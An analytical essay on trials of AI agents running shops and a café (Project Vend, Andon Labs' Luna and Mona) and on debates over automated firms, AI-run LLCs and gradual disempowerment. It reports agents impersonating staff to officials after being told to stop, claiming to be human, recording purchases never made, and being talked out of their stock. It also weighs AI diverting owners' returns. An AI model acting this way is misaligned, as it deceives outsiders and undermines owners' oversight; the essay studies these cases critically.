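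The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and charged $3 for a drink that employees could get free from the fridge next to the shop. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude said it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. Around 1 April, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

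Anthropic's follow-up report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and another AI agent as chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. Claude still couldn't pay for anything itself, so a person checked each purchase. One of the most useful changes was making Claude look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic compares this to bureaucracy, which helps employees avoid mistakes others have already made.

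The agents still relied on people to correct their mistakes. Claude and its AI chief executive were ready to lock in the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claude offered another employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Someone else convinced it that the staff had elected a man called Mihir as chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to reinstate the AI. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), journalists at the Wall Street Journal talked a similar machine into giving away its entire stock.

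By June 2026, Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doubted that people could run the vending business much better than the AI agent. Lichtenberg (2026) reports this opinion in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* but gives no financial accounts to support it.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in April 2026. The table draws on *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), and *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026).

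| | Andon Market, San Francisco | Café in Stockholm |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Luna, which uses Claude | Mona, which uses Google's Gemini |
| Starting budget | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| What the agent arranged | Brand, stock, prices, opening hours, hiring | Suppliers, outdoor seating permit, internet, hiring |
| What people did | Signed the lease, employed the staff, ran the shop floor | Prepared and served the food |
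| Result | No profit by August | Sales of $5,700 in about four weeks, still no profit in November |

Luna had predicted that the shop would make a profit within three months, which its founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In Stockholm, Mona spent more than $16,000 in the first four weeks, partly on setting up the café. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could consider at once. By November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

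These losses don't show that a person would have done better. New cafés often lose money, and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager. The mistakes are more informative, because an ordinary manager would rarely make them.

Petersson said in June that AI agents were running real businesses with no human decision-maker. Luna's first dismissal of a worker doesn't fit that description. The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of an attendance policy it wrote months before, so Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. This was level 2 delegation. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

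Some of Mona's mistakes affected people outside the business. It wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it wrote again under a colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It also sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to undo orders. Willison (2026) argues that such experiments steal time from people who never agreed to take part, and that a person should approve any action that affects outsiders. Andon Labs pays for unwanted gloves, but officials and suppliers lose the time they spend on Mona's emails, so the company has less reason to check the emails.

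In a separate test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and compete to earn the most real money. Eight of the businesses it lists, including one that prints funeral programmes, had made 11 sales in total, and each had lost between $18 and $503.

### Why a fully automated firm might win

Petersson thinks the danger to existing companies will come from new ones "that basically have no humans in them at all". In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains why such firms might win. He assumes AI that can do basically anything a person can, and he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right.

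The first advantage, which Hendrycks also emphasises, is that software is easy to copy. Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would all follow the same strategy, and none would put personal aims ahead of the company's.

Project Vend suggests that copying a manager also copies the manager's faults. The AI chief executive was supposed to stop Claude from being too generous, but it used the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic says the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

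If a shopkeeper makes a bad deal in 10% of sales, a manager who catches nine in ten of those deals reduces the rate to 1%. A manager who shares the shopkeeper's judgement, and so catches only one in ten, reduces it to 9%. A firm could reduce this problem by using a different model to check the first, but then it would no longer be the work of the single mind Patel imagines.

The shop also had the kind of conflict between owner and manager that Patel expects copying to remove. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it put being nice ahead of the owner's interests. Patel could reply that a company can correct such a fault in every copy at once, whereas it would have to persuade 30,000 human managers one by one. That advantage depends on somebody noticing the fault.

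Patel's second advantage is that a central AI would absorb whatever its copies learned, perhaps through direct changes to the numbers that make up the model, with almost nothing lost in communication. Nobody tried this in the shops, where agents relied on written notes and messages. Luna forgot its own policy, and Mona forgot what it had ordered. Claude and its chief executive could exchange messages instantly, but sometimes spent the night writing to each other about "eternal transcendence". Being software is not enough to make agents share knowledge well, and the shops improved when people gave Claude better records and procedures.

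The third advantage is that an AI chief executive could read every customer message and review every piece of code, while a human chief executive sees summaries. Luna had security cameras, email and a phone line, but took months to act on a worker's lateness. In another test, about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before.

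Running more copies of the agent, one for each request, might have solved this, but every copy costs money. A company the size of Google could spread that cost over far more sales than a café with ten customers a day. It also has far more to coordinate, so small shops are a poor test of the benefits Patel has in mind. Petersson suggests a better test, in which a large company lets AI run a shadow copy of its business and sees where the copy fails.

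Patel's most important point for the competition argument, which follows the writer Gwern Branwen, is that the best companies don't take over every industry because they can't copy themselves. In the Indian textile experiment, for example, good practices spread slowly between firms and often disappeared when a plant got a new manager. Software would keep those practices. Project Vend opened in two more cities without having to train a new shopkeeper. If whole firms could copy themselves like this, they would meet Lewontin's condition that later versions resemble earlier ones, and selection could work much faster than it has among human firms. But selection would spread automated firms only if they outgrew their rivals, and Andon Labs' shop and café have yet to make a profit.

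Patel doesn't expect one giant firm to replace the market, because even a very clever planner needs profits and losses to learn whether its plans work. He also admits that automation would worsen the conflict between managers and shareholders, because AI managers would know everything about the company while its shareholders would know "roughly nothing".

### Whether a company needs people

Company law puts some limits on how far an AI can replace the people in charge. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* that corporate directors must be human in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered. An AI therefore can't sit on the board, although the directors could approve everything it recommends.

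The rules are looser for a limited liability company, or LLC, which doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, can largely decide how to run it. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern described how this freedom might leave a program in control.

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an agreement that commits the company to act as the program directs.
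3. The founder gives the company some assets and resigns.

The program would not be a legal person, but it would control an LLC, a legal person that can own property and sign contracts. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that the founder's agreement could override this rule.

Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thought the method would work and found this alarming, because criminals could use such companies and governments that compete for company registrations would have little reason to ban them. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer, replied that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts would not accept a result no legislature had intended. Bayern defended his reading in 2019, but the courts do not seem to have settled the question.

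None of the trials used this method. A copy of the Andon Market homepage describes the shop as "AI-owned" and includes a message signed "Luna, Owner". But Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the workers, so it would have to pay the rent and wages if Luna spent the whole budget.

An AI agent can't legally owe damages, so the business that uses it is usually liable for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

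A company's owners may still avoid most of the cost, because they normally lose only what they invested. Courts can sometimes make owners pay more, for instance if the owners were personally at fault.

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AIs but owned by identifiable people. Each of its actions would carry a digital certificate, so that anyone it harmed could trace the company and its owners. The AI in charge could give other agents limited powers, but the company couldn't avoid liability by claiming that an agent had exceeded them. Owners would keep their limited liability, partly because they often couldn't have prevented the harm. The law would instead take money from the company, and Arbel and colleagues expect this to improve the behavior of agents that need the money for their own goals.

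Project Vend gives a reason to doubt that fines would deter an AI agent. Claude's stated goal was profit, but it went back to offering discounts after an employee explained why they made no sense. Fines will deter an agent only if it understands why it lost the money and then acts differently. More capable agents may do that, but a legislature would want evidence before replacing human supervision with fines.

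### Whether owners would keep control

Delaware's rule keeps people on the board, and the A-corp would keep them as owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson responds to the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that competition will push people out of economic and political decisions. He thinks ownership is enough to prevent the worst outcome.

Davidson accepts that rivalry can make an owner let AI make decisions, but sees no reason it would make her give AI the assets. She could compete just as well by telling AI to earn as much as possible for her, without ever checking on it. Income that now goes to workers would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AIs earned wages, competition among cheap copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

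He therefore expects power to become extremely concentrated among a small number of political leaders, executives and investors, instead of everybody losing it. If these people had truthful AI advisers, they would see a loss of control coming and have strong reason to cooperate to prevent it. This outcome wouldn't be a merger, because the owners could still replace the AI, but everyone else would still lose power.

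In the discussion below Davidson's post, Kulveit replies that property rights depend on a state to enforce them. People who live entirely on investments depend more on the state's protection because, unlike people who can work, they can't survive the loss of their savings. People can also keep a formal right after losing the power that came with it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though the king no longer has much say in how the government spends it. Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, and not necessarily the person nominally in charge of it.

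Kulveit makes a similar point about culture. Davidson expects rich people to get the culture they want because they can pay for it. Kulveit answers that culture shapes what people want. He gives the example of Elon Musk, whose opinions seem to be influenced by anonymous social media accounts run by people with hardly any money.

David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new industrial wealth went to others. He fears that the owners of an AI economy could end up like powerless heads of state, in charge of something they don't understand. But he says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why the owners couldn't keep collecting a small share of the income forever.

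The history of monarchy supports this argument less than it seems to. One commenter on Davidson's post points out that English kings lost power through force or the threat of it, rather than gradually. Charles I was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The people who took power from kings and aristocrats also had aims of their own. An AI that reliably did what its owner wanted would have no such aims, so the comparison works only if the AI is less obedient or if other people use AI against the owner.

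Davidson's argument also has a gap, because an owner who never checks her AI may not notice when it stops working for her. Suppose a company could earn its owners 10% a year, but its AI diverts two percentage points to its own projects, leaving them 8%. If similar companies pay 10%, the owners can see that something is wrong, so competition helps them. But 8% looks normal if every company uses the same model and loses the same two points.

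Kulveit and Duvenaud explain how ownership might come to mean less, but they mostly don't explain why competition between companies would cause this. Even if a company had beaten all its rivals, its owners could be disempowered by a government that confiscates their shares or a public that decides AIs deserve them. Another co-author of the paper better explains how competition could matter. If trustworthy AI is slower or more expensive than the alternatives, firms that insist on it may lose to firms that don't. Davidson agrees that competition could push people to hand decisions to AI they shouldn't trust. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much performance an owner must give up to get a trustworthy AI, which none of these trials measured.

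Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions would be bad, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an AI that really served their interests might govern better. He thinks refusing to hand control to such an AI could be a grave mistake. Kulveit asks whose interests it would serve. An AI loyal to the American government as an institution might leave the president with no role beyond signing documents, while one loyal to the president could make him a dictator.

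The benefits Davidson describes come from letting a good AI decide, and people could get them without a merger if they kept the power to take back control of the decisions. That power would be very valuable if they were wrong to trust the AI, and they would rarely need it otherwise. But it might be expensive to keep, because a company would have to keep employing people who understood the business well enough to run it.

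### The six tests

The timing of these trials counts against the idea that competition forces businesses to delegate to AI. Andon Labs put agents in charge to see what would happen, at a time when no rival café had pulled ahead by replacing its manager with an AI.

Shops and cafés face plenty of competition, but Andon Labs could cover the losses from its own and also gained publicity from them. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market Andon Labs. An independent owner who depended on the café's income would probably have replaced Mona long before November. On the intensity test, stronger competition would therefore have reduced delegation here.

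As far as anyone can tell, ordinary shops haven't yet suffered for refusing to use an AI manager. Petersson estimates that full replacement by AI is zero years away for vending machines, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. If he is right about Walmart, how its competitors fare will test the claim about competition much better than a café does.

These businesses have delegated more deeply to AI than the others. Luna chose what kind of shop to create, and the models in Make Me a Million-Bench choose what business to enter. This comes close to level 5, but people gave the AIs the aim of making a profit. People also gave them this authority without any pressure from rivals, so deep delegation isn't by itself a sign of competition.

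The owners can easily reverse the arrangement by switching off the agent and hiring a manager. Mona's second impersonation shows that telling an agent to stop may not be enough. Vendo refused when a journalist told it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. This refusal is less worrying than it sounds, because the journalist was a customer, and a human shopkeeper would also refuse to resign at a customer's request.

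Anthropic gave the shop the goal of making a profit, but Claude's training to be helpful pulled the shop towards pleasing its customers. Park's experiments had suggested this kind of drift. The people running Project Vend noticed it because the shop was losing money, and it might have gone on for much longer if the shop had been profitable. They corrected much of the problem with new instructions and tools.
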